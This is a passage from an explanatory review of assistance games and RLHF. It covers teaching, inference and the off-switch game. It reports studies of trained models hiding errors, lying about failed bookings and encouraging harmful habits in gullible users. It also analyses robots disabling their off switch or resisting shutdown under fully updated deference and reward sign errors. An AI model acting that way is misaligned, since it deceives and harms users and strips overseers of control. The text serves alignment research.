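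A single policy also leads to better questions. Shah imagined a household robot that at first only learns its owner's preferences. It asks when they like to eat dinner, which is reasonable, but then it asks what colour they would paint the house and where they would want to hide if aliens landed from Mars. The last two answers are part of θ, but the robot is unlikely ever to need them. If the right hiding place is worth 10,000 points and the chance of a landing is one in a million, the answer is worth at most 0.01 points, while the interruption loses 1 point. An assistant can make that comparison because it can predict what it is likely to be doing, so it can put off the question until there are signs of a landing.

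The assistant can often learn what a person wants from their ordinary actions, without asking. In another of Shah's examples, a robot starts on the dirty dishes, which need doing whatever its owner wants. When the owner begins to collect ingredients for a pie, the robot notices and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. With standard IRL, the robot would first have to watch someone bake a pie from start to finish, and could help only the next time.

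All these advantages assume ideal agents. Shah said that the paper is about whether optimal behaviour under each model is what people want, not how to produce it. Computing an ideal assistant's behaviour exactly is infeasible for most realistic problems, so a reward learner that engineers can build may well be more useful.

Shah also distinguishes how engineers train a system from how the system then behaves. Training on human feedback can produce a system that behaves like an assistant. If raters consistently prefer a chatbot that asks a sensible question before it starts an ambiguous job, it will learn to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues complain that RLHF discourages such questions, because developers usually collect ratings for single replies, and a question rarely looks as good as an answer. Developers could address that complaint by having people rate whole conversations, which would still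 be RLHF.

### The incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues make the bolder claim that assistance games remove an incentive RLHF creates to deceive people. RLHF scores a system by people's judgements of its work, and it can improve those judgements by fooling people. An assistance game scores the assistant by the true reward, which doesn't go up when somebody believes something false. The argument holds only if RLHF rewards appearances, trained systems respond to that incentive, and the true reward is available to the assistant in a usable form.

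*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log, so a rater who finds no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

In an invented example of this problem, a failed installation scores −5 for the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden fault takes longer to find. Leaving the computer alone scores 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks that a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely will expect a score of −3. That is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so the rater prefers the run with the hidden error, and training on such preferences teaches the agent to hide its failures.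 The rater prefers the run with the visible error only if they think the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is above 5/6.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: a policy looks better to the rater and also makes the rater overestimate it by more. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite fault, *overjustification*, in which the agent wastes effort proving that it did the work. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on what happened last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases in which a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater. If RLHF favours a policy that is worse than the truly best one, and does not favour the truly best one equally, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

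The theorem doesn't imply that RLHF always goes wrong. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give accurate feedback without seeing anything, by calculating how often the agent hides failures, but no real rater can do that.

The clearest demonstration that trained systems respond to the incentive comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.

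In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some gave positive feedback when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged only them. It treated everyone else properly, so its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

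The users were language models, and in the booking experiment all of them rewarded the lie. The results therefore show what behavior training can produce when the incentive exists, but they are little evidence of how often real users provide that incentive. Paid raters are probably harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF misled real human evaluators, though with less at stake.

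Results from comparisons of finished models are more mixed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models deceived less than their base versions in cooperative conversations, up to 70% less in one about nutrition. In a conversation about housing, where deception helped with the task, deception was 32% higher after instruction tuning in a small Llama model and 235% higher in a large one. Instruction tuning includes more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show whether raters caused the increase. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute deception by AI agents to evaluators seeing mainly the final result, and train a monitor to examine everything the agent did.

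RLHF can reward deception, and models can learn it. The original CIRL game is a poor test of whether an assistant would also deceive, because the person sees the whole state of the world and the assistant has no failed bookings to hide. A fair comparison has to let the assistant see things that the person can't.

In the failed booking example, the assistant knows that the tool returned an error and that its user wants to travel. A user who wrongly believes they have a ticket is no closer to travelling and may lose the chance to book one. Lying therefore lowers the expected reward, even if it pleases the user. The user's approval is evidence about θ and has no value of its own. The claim by Laidlaw and colleagues holds in this case.

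But it holds only if the assistant interprets the approval correctly. Suppose the assistant assumes, as in standard RLHF, that users see everything. If it mistakenly reported a success and got a warm reply, it would conclude that the user knew about the failure and didn't mind. Lang and colleagues note that RLHF can be seen as a special case of assistance in which the person can act only by giving feedback. A mistaken assumption about what people can see causes the same problem in either framework.

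The users of the simulated therapist present a harder problem because they approve of bad advice even though nothing is hidden from them. Suppose the assistant starts out 10% sure that encouragement would be good for a particular user. In its human model, people approve of good advice 88% of the time and bad advice 12% of the time. One positive response raises the 10% to 45%, and a second raises it to 86%. The assistant then encourages the habit because it estimates that this is probably good for the user, and it does as much harm as the model that Williams and colleagues trained. If its human model included the fact that this user approves of whatever the therapist suggests, the responses would carry no information and the probability would stay at 10%. Scoring the assistant by the true reward therefore protects the user only if somebody has built the user's gullibility into the human model.

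Even a correct model of the human may not be enough. Lang and colleagues worked out what a system could learn from unlimited feedback if it knew exactly what raters see and believe. In some cases the feedback determines the reward, and small errors in the model of the rater cause only small errors in the result. In others, very different rewards would produce identical feedback. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Feedback based on the log therefore can't rule out a reward that treats switching them off as immensely valuable, and a system that settled on this reward would still hide errors. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, modelling the rater's view led to the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had left the reward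 ambiguous, as it had in the fourth test, where the agent kept hiding its errors.

An assistant has more ways to deal with this kind of ambiguity than a system that only receives ratings. It can start from a prior that makes it unlikely that a user values suppressed error messages for their own sake, or it can ask the user. The designer has to supply a sensible prior and a way to ask. An assistant that shares the person's reward may still act in ways that give the person less information about the world, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines when this would happen.

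Training is also difficult because nobody can look up θ for a real user. Laidlaw and colleagues can score their assistant by the true reward because they choose θ for each practice game and simulate the person who has it. Engineers checking the assistant's work with real people have to rely on what those people do and say, which may be based on a false belief, such as thinking they have a ticket when they don't.

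## How the person teaches and how the assistant interprets

Someone shows a robot the way across a park by walking it once. The robot knows that the pavement is fine to walk on, but not whether the grass is. If the grass is fine, the two routes are equally good. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use this example to distinguish four ways of acting and interpreting, each of which builds on the one before:

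- An *expert* ignores the robot. If the grass is fine, the expert takes each route half the time. If not, the expert keeps to the pavement.
- A *literal* robot assumes that it is watching an expert.
- A *pedagogic* person anticipates a literal robot, and so always crosses the grass when the grass is fine, because that settles the question.
- A *pragmatic* robot assumes that it is watching a pedagogic person.

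Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the grass is fine, and the person keeps to the pavement. The literal robot lowers the chance to 1/3, because an expert might have taken the pavement even if the grass were fine. The pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were fine. The pragmatic robot has concluded too much if the person wasn't thinking about the robot, and the literal robot has concluded too little if the person was teaching.

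The levels could continue with a person who anticipates the pragmatic robot, and so on. Most research stops at these four levels or looks for a pair of policies that further reasoning would not change.

### The 2016 navigation experiment

Teaching added less than half a percent to the total in the office-supplies game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried it on a larger problem, where it mattered much more. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward for each square depends on its distance from several fixed points, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1. The robot is given the points' locations but has to infer the weights, using a standard IRL method.

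An expert goes straight to the most rewarding square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. To produce a more instructive demonstration, the simulated teacher picks the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) records how much the route involves each point, and φ(τ)·θ is the reward the person collects along the way. φ_θ is the average record the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The second term therefore penalizes the teacher for looking like someone who wants something else, and η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to avoid that. On one map with two rewarding areas, the expert visited only the better one, while the teacher visited both.

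Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 points on the map. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate of θ and not on the true value. They also measured how far the estimate was from the truth in the routes it predicts and in the rewards it assigns. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis (lower is better):

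| Measure | 3 points: expert | 3 points: teacher | 10 points: expert | 10 points: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in predicted routes | 5.5 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching helped on every measure. With ten points, the error in the robot's estimate of the rewards hardly fell, but regret fell by almost three-quarters. The robot apparently still got much of the reward wrong, but mostly in ways that made little difference to where it should go.

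The results also depended on how much noise the robot expected in the person's behaviour, and regret was lowest when it expected a moderate amount. A robot that expects random steering learns nothing from any route. If it expects perfect steering, the teacher can't show it which set of weights is right, because many sets share the same best route.

All of these teachers were simulated. They planned their routes using the robot's own learning method, which a real teacher would have to guess, and the experimenters tuned η beforehand.

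### Whether people teach

In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked sixty people online to cross a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Every player knew which colours were safe. Some played only for points. Others also knew that another person would watch their route, use it as a guide on a new grid, and earn the original player a bonus.

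The people with an audience took odd routes. They stepped on several safe colours when they could have used only plain white tiles, and they doubled back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people without an audience. Teaching did not lower their own scores in this game. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes the demonstrator is an expert, learned the rewards better from the odd routes than from the efficient ones.

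Those people had a clear instruction to teach and a bonus. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, left out the instruction. Eighty pairs of people played a game in which one player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could help or pass. Some useful first moves revealed more about the goal than others. In one layout, carrying a blue block to room C and lifting a green block off a blue one both bring the goal one move closer, but the first fits six possible goals and the second fits twelve. The players with the goal tended to choose more revealing first moves than they would have by picking useful moves at random.

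The helpers were cautious and passed on more than 40% of their first turns. An assistant should behave roughly this way when it expects to learn more soon. But both players were human, and each could assume that the other reasoned in a familiar way. People know much less about how a robot will interpret them.

### Teaching in the middle of a task

In the navigation experiment, the person finishes teaching before the robot starts work. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies a model of human teaching from cognitive science to a game where both players work throughout. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action depends on the robot's belief as well as on the state of the world, and it includes the benefit of what the robot will later do with what it learns from that action. The person therefore teaches when a better-informed robot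 would be more useful, and otherwise works on the task directly.

The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief, so the person's rule for acting and the robot's rule for interpreting must be consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues look for a consistent pair at each step, working backwards from the end of the game.

The test is a cooking game called ChefWorld. The person wants soup, but the robot thinks it is making salad, and the person can't tell it otherwise. Both can slice and chop, but only the robot can purée the tomatoes and toast the bread. On the second turn, the person waits. Someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that the person wants soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but doesn't work this out, because it assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe.

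With four possible recipes, the teams made the right one this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Expert and literal robot | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5 the difference between the teams is very large, but at β = 1 the person is so erratic that neither team does much better than the one-in-four chance of guessing the recipe. These results come from calculations that all assume the person behaves exactly as the robot expects.

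Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports simulations of the same game in which the person could differ from the one the robot had trained with. Teams succeeded more than 90% of the time if the person was pedagogic, even when the person made mistakes. If the person acted as an expert, teams succeeded about 70% of the time when the person was rational and about 40% when the person was not. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the person behaves, which a designer doesn't control.

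Cooking also limits how badly the players can misunderstand each other. A person who wants soup still has to make soup, so their signals stay close to the useful actions. This limit disappears when an action serves only as a signal, as the choice of route did on the lava maps. Hadfield-Menell shows that in such cases the result can be arbitrarily bad if the assistant interprets the signals differently from how the person meant them.

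### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that with a literal robot, a person may have no way to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both of the remaining blocks beside the stack. Shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

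Let *b* be the robot's starting probability for shape A. An expert who wants A has to place a block beside the stack. An expert who wants B can start with either block, and so places it beside the stack half the time. When the person does place a block there, the literal robot's belief in A becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the *inference ceiling*. Assuming the person is more reliable cannot raise it, because the formula already describes a person who never makes a mistake. If *b* is 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it places its block on top and completes B. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and places its own block beside the stack, which also completes B.

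So whenever *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants A can't stop the robot from building B. The example leaves out speech and unusual moves, such as putting a block far away. The same kind of limit appears in any game where an expert's best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

One round of best responses removes it. Suppose the person now anticipates a literal robot that sometimes errs, with a β of 1. When *b* is 0.2, this robot follows a block beside the stack with another one there 34% of the time. After a block on top, it adds another on top only 12% of the time. The person can expect these totals:

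| The person wants | Placing a block beside the stack | Placing a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B now has a reason to place a block on top of the stack, which leaves placing one beside it to people who want A. A pragmatic robot that has inferred this treats a block beside the stack as proof of A, however unlikely it thought A was before. The opposite code would work less well because a person who wants A would have to start by misplacing a block. This convention is therefore easier to settle on than a code for the lava maps.

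The argument works only if the literal robot that the person imagines has a small chance of making a mistake. Otherwise, it would complete B after either move, and the person would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. The person also has to be fairly reliable. With the robot's β still at 1, a person with a β of 2 raises the pragmatic robot's belief in A to only 42%, which is not enough to change what it builds. A person with a β of 5 raises it to 71%.

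Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough in games they call *action-separable*. In these games, every goal has its own signalling actions, and a team that uses them earns as much reward as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start. The resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game. Their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. The office-supplies game doesn't qualify, because a person who makes one of each item to inform the robot usually gives up a little reward.

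The block-building test was a calculation with no human participants. As the person became more reliable, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty. This held for all starting beliefs. A harder case remains open, where the same action is the best signal for several goals, so it narrows down the possible goals but doesn't identify which one the person has.

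### When the robot misjudges the person

A robot usually can't tell whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, missing a lesson or imagining one, and prove that imagining one is never better. In any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank like this, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. expert, literal robot
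4. expert, pragmatic robot

The proof ranks the four pairs in three steps. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as an expert. An expert does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to an expert. The ranking holds even if the person is irrational in many ways, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse.

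The block game illustrates the ranking. If 20% of people want shape A, the robot knows this, and neither player makes mistakes, the average totals are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot loses points when an expert who wants B happens to start beside the stack. The robot takes the starting position as a signal, which the expert didn't intend, and builds A.

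Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. As the proof suggests, a pragmatic robot watching people who were just playing did significantly worse than a literal robot watching people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both watched people who were teaching, where the pragmatic robot should have had the advantage. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is still surprising, because the pragmatic robot's model of teaching came from cognitive science and used settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match human demonstrations.

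Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't always follow the pedagogic model. It fit only 70.0% of the teachers better than the expert model did, while the expert model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

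A better model of people may not fix this problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the expert and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. They point out that a model that predicts actions better can still be worse for inferring goals.

Their numerical example can be set in a kitchen. On three mornings the owner wants coffee, and goes to the coffee maker twice and sits down once. On six mornings the owner wants tea, and goes to the kettle four times and sits down twice. In an accurate model, the owner sits down a third of the time whichever drink they want, so a robot that starts at 50–50 learns nothing about the drink when the owner sits down. Another model wrongly assumes that the owner sits down two-thirds of the time when they want tea. The nine mornings are only a quarter as likely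 under this model as under the accurate one, but it leads the robot to guess tea when the owner sits down, which is right two times out of three. This advantage depends on the robot's starting belief being off. If the robot started with tea at two to one, as in the record, the accurate model would be better both at predicting what the owner does and at inferring which drink they want.

A robot could also try to learn how a particular person teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that a robot learned the reward more accurately when it kept a probability for each possible teaching strategy and updated these probabilities along with its belief about θ. This result is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's with the mixture, but theirs has the advantage of coming from real people's routes.

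### The case for a robot that people can steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome because it responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

In the block game, the pragmatic robot always places its block beside the stack, so the person's move alone decides which shape they get. If the person has placed a block beside the stack, the robot infers that they want A, which needs another one there. If the person has placed a block on top, the robot infers that they want B, which needs one beside the stack. When the literal robot starts with a low probability for A, it changes its move to suit the person's and builds B every time.

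Control matters most when the robot starts with the wrong belief. An expert averages 1.2 points with a pragmatic robot and 1.6 with a literal one if 20% of people want A, as the robot believes. If the robot believes this but half of them want A, the expert averages 1.5 points with the pragmatic robot and 1.0 with the literal one. Given the same belief, the expert does better with the pragmatic robot whenever more than a third of people want A. This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, because the ranking assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, which requires the right prior.

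People can also learn from their mistakes. Someone who wanted B and got A from the pragmatic robot can try placing a block on top next time, but someone who wants A from the literal robot has nothing better to try.

The reply therefore answers the worry about overconfident robots well, but it answers Milli and Dragan only partly. When the robot's prior is right, an expert still does worse with the pragmatic robot, and people who don't know they have control gain little from it. If the person gives a single demonstration and then leaves, they may never find out that the robot misunderstood. The reply also doesn't explain the human data, in which the literal robot did comparably well even with people who were trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the point briefly, in their discussion of earlier work, and don't test it with people.

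Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach. Teaching a robot is hard partly because people usually can't see what it has learned so far, whereas a human student nods or looks lost. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot indicate its guess at the correct next action. They tested this with a virtual character and with a PR2 research robot, which signalled with its gaze, and found that such feedback can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do. In the park, a robot that looked along the pavement when the grass would have been quicker would show its teacher that it needed another lesson.

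## Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be switched off, and when it stops

A robot that shows people what it is about to do gives them a chance to stop it, but this helps only if the robot lets them. A capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve that objective once it is switched off (in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead").

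*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a small assistance game in which the robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone, because it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to know.

### The off-switch game

A household robot is thinking about clearing the old food out of the fridge. The owner would probably be glad, which is worth 10 points, but some of the food may be for tonight's dinner, in which case clearing it out loses 20. The owner knows which it is. The robot gives the good case a probability of 80%. It moves first and has three choices:

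- act at once, by disabling the switch or simply not asking
- announce the plan and wait, so that the owner can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Acting at once earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot waits, a sensible owner allows the plan when it is worth 10 points and switches the robot off when the plan would lose 20, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot should wait, even though it is fairly sure the owner will say yes, because being switched off saves them both 20 points when the plan is bad.

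The same reasoning works for any action. Let U be the action's value to the owner. Waiting earns the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the owner's help, the robot can earn E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is larger. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If acting is better than switching off, Δ is the average loss the owner prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. If switching off is better, Δ is the average gain the owner makes possible, E[max(U, 0)]. Δ is always the smaller of these two amounts, neither of which can be negative. In the fridge example, the amounts are 4 and 8, so Δ is 4.

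This is Theorem 1 of the paper. With a rational owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning supports a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has negative expected value. The value can't be negative because the recipient can always ignore the information. Here the information is whether U is above or below zero, and the owner reveals it by pressing the switch or leaving it alone.

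A robot that treats the switch as a hazard doesn't get this benefit. Suppose lightning would shut it down 20% of the time while it waited, whatever the state of the fridge. Waiting would then earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, less than acting at once. A machine with a fixed objective is in the same position when a person reaches for the switch, because it learns nothing about its objective from the press.

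The theorem assumes that the robot and the owner have the same payoff, the robot is uncertain, the owner chooses well, asking doesn't lower the payoff, and the robot has a correct model of the owner and of what the owner might want. It also assumes that the owner knows at least as much about the action as the robot does, and has preferences definite enough for U to describe.

### When the person makes mistakes

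Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting then earns

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*,

which is more than 4 as long as *e* is below 1/3. So the robot will put up with an owner who is wrong almost a third of the time. It becomes much less tolerant as it grows more confident:

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the owner is never wrong | Waiting is best while the owner's error rate is below |
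|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

The robot tolerates the most error from its owner at 67%, because acting and switching itself off are then equally good and it has no preference between them. Below 67%, the robot switches itself off if the owner is wrong too often. A completely certain robot waits only for an owner who never makes a mistake.

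An assistant can be right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch more or less at random, so it would be irresponsible to provide one.

They also worked out the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

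Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, regardless of U.

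In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the bell-curve assumption and allowed any pattern of human error. Whether the assistant lets itself be switched off then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person decides correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

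Separating the two kinds of mistake shows that an owner's caution can give the robot a reason not to ask. In the fridge example, acting without asking is worth 4 points. If the owner approves everything, waiting is also worth 8 − 4 = 4 points, so the robot loses nothing by asking. If a nervous owner blocks every bad plan but also 60% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 points. The robot therefore acts without asking the nervous owner, even though that owner would have caught all of its mistakes.

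A designer might try to keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulations where the robot received a noisy clue about U. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want doesn't know which plan to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

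### Repeated decisions and the price of asking

The original game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down misses no later rounds. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lets the game run longer. It examines how much *corrigibility*, the property of allowing oneself to be corrected or switched off, remains after small, realistic changes to the game.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the owner tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might be good, and there are 99 rounds left to use it. Its best policy is to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the second action in the next. The robot therefore disobeys the command even though it and the owner are both perfectly rational.

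Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the owner a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal and leaves the robot running. An owner who says "shut off" instead of "wait" must think the robot has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so the robot gains nothing by staying on.

Longer games also involve longer plans, which people find harder to judge. The robot could ask for approval before every small step, but an assistant that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate is close to useless. As in the morning drinks example, an ideal assistant that accounts for the burden of interruptions will sometimes act without asking, even if the owner is never wrong.

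Small steps can also be hard to judge. A commenter on the post gave the example of a person approving what a machine sends over the internet one bit at a time. The person could read every bit and still have no idea what the message will do.

The robots that fail in these examples mostly pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan the owner has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But their evidence that failures are mild comes from cases where the robot's model of the owner is correct, and a robot with a wrong model can do much worse.

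### Fully updated deference

As the fridge robot's confidence rises from 80% to 99%, the error rate it will tolerate falls from a third to 2%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, based an objection on this pattern, called the problem of *fully updated deference*. An uncertain assistant defers because it can learn from people, so its reason to defer weakens as it learns and disappears once it has learned all it can.

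A capable assistant may not even wait until then. Suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 points. The robot has another idea. It could disable the switch, study the owner until it can tell a good plan from a bad one with only a 1% chance of error, and then decide for itself. That is worth 8 − 0.12 = 7.88, so the robot should disable the switch now, while it is still quite uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this possibility as an important limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information. (An owner who is never wrong is safe from it, because nothing can earn more than 8.)

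Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the problem in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted an AI that would learn preferences from people without removing the machinery that adjusts its preferences or manipulating people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. They also didn't want it to predict which preferences it would end up with, adopt them immediately, and ignore the people trying to tell it that the learning had gone wrong.

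Defenders of assistance games reply that an assistant with nothing left to learn *should* act. The points in the example measure how much each outcome is worth to the owner. If the robot can judge the plan with a 1% error rate, the owner gets 7.88 points by losing control of the switch and 6.8 by keeping it. Insisting on the switch at that stage would let the owner's mistakes get in the way of what the owner wants.

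But the 1% is the robot's own estimate. If it actually misjudges half of all plans, the owner gets 8 − 6 = 2 points instead of 6.8, and can no longer do anything about it. More evidence will correct the robot only if its prior gives some probability to what the owner wants, and if it has a correct model of how the owner's behaviour reflects those wants.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain which colour that is. It could spend years asking people and changing its mind about the colour without ever considering that they might not want the paperclips. Once it has settled on a colour, or has run out of ways to find out, it behaves exactly like a machine with a fixed objective.

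The reply and the objection are compatible because only the reply assumes a correct prior. People want an off switch mainly for failures nobody foresaw, and a bad prior is one such failure. The objection therefore shows that uncertainty about preferences can't be relied on to make up for a bad prior. But a well-specified assistant does have a reason not to disable its off switch while it is still learning and has no better way to learn.

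### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how small the mistake can be. An assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which, so the risky action either earns 2 points or loses 50. In one assistant out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. That assistant calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 points in 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average is negative however well the person plays.

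Adding an off switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty assistant thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so it can only interpret a command to shut down as one of the occasional mistakes its human model allows for. The assistant has a correct prior over θ and is uncertain about θ, as Theorem 1 seems to require, but the theorem doesn't apply because the assistant is wrong about how θ affects the reward.

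Carey then tries an assistant that is hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky path anyway. This earns 1 point with each of the nine sound assistants and 0 with the faulty one, an average of 0.9. The remedy still fails if the assistant can avoid the states in which the switch works, because the faulty one will do so.

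Rewarding the assistant for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, assistants that work correctly shut down too, and no work gets done. A subtler scheme, called *utility indifference*, gives the assistant exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce the assistant's reward. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the switch contains parts the assistant could use for something else, a faulty assistant avoids it.

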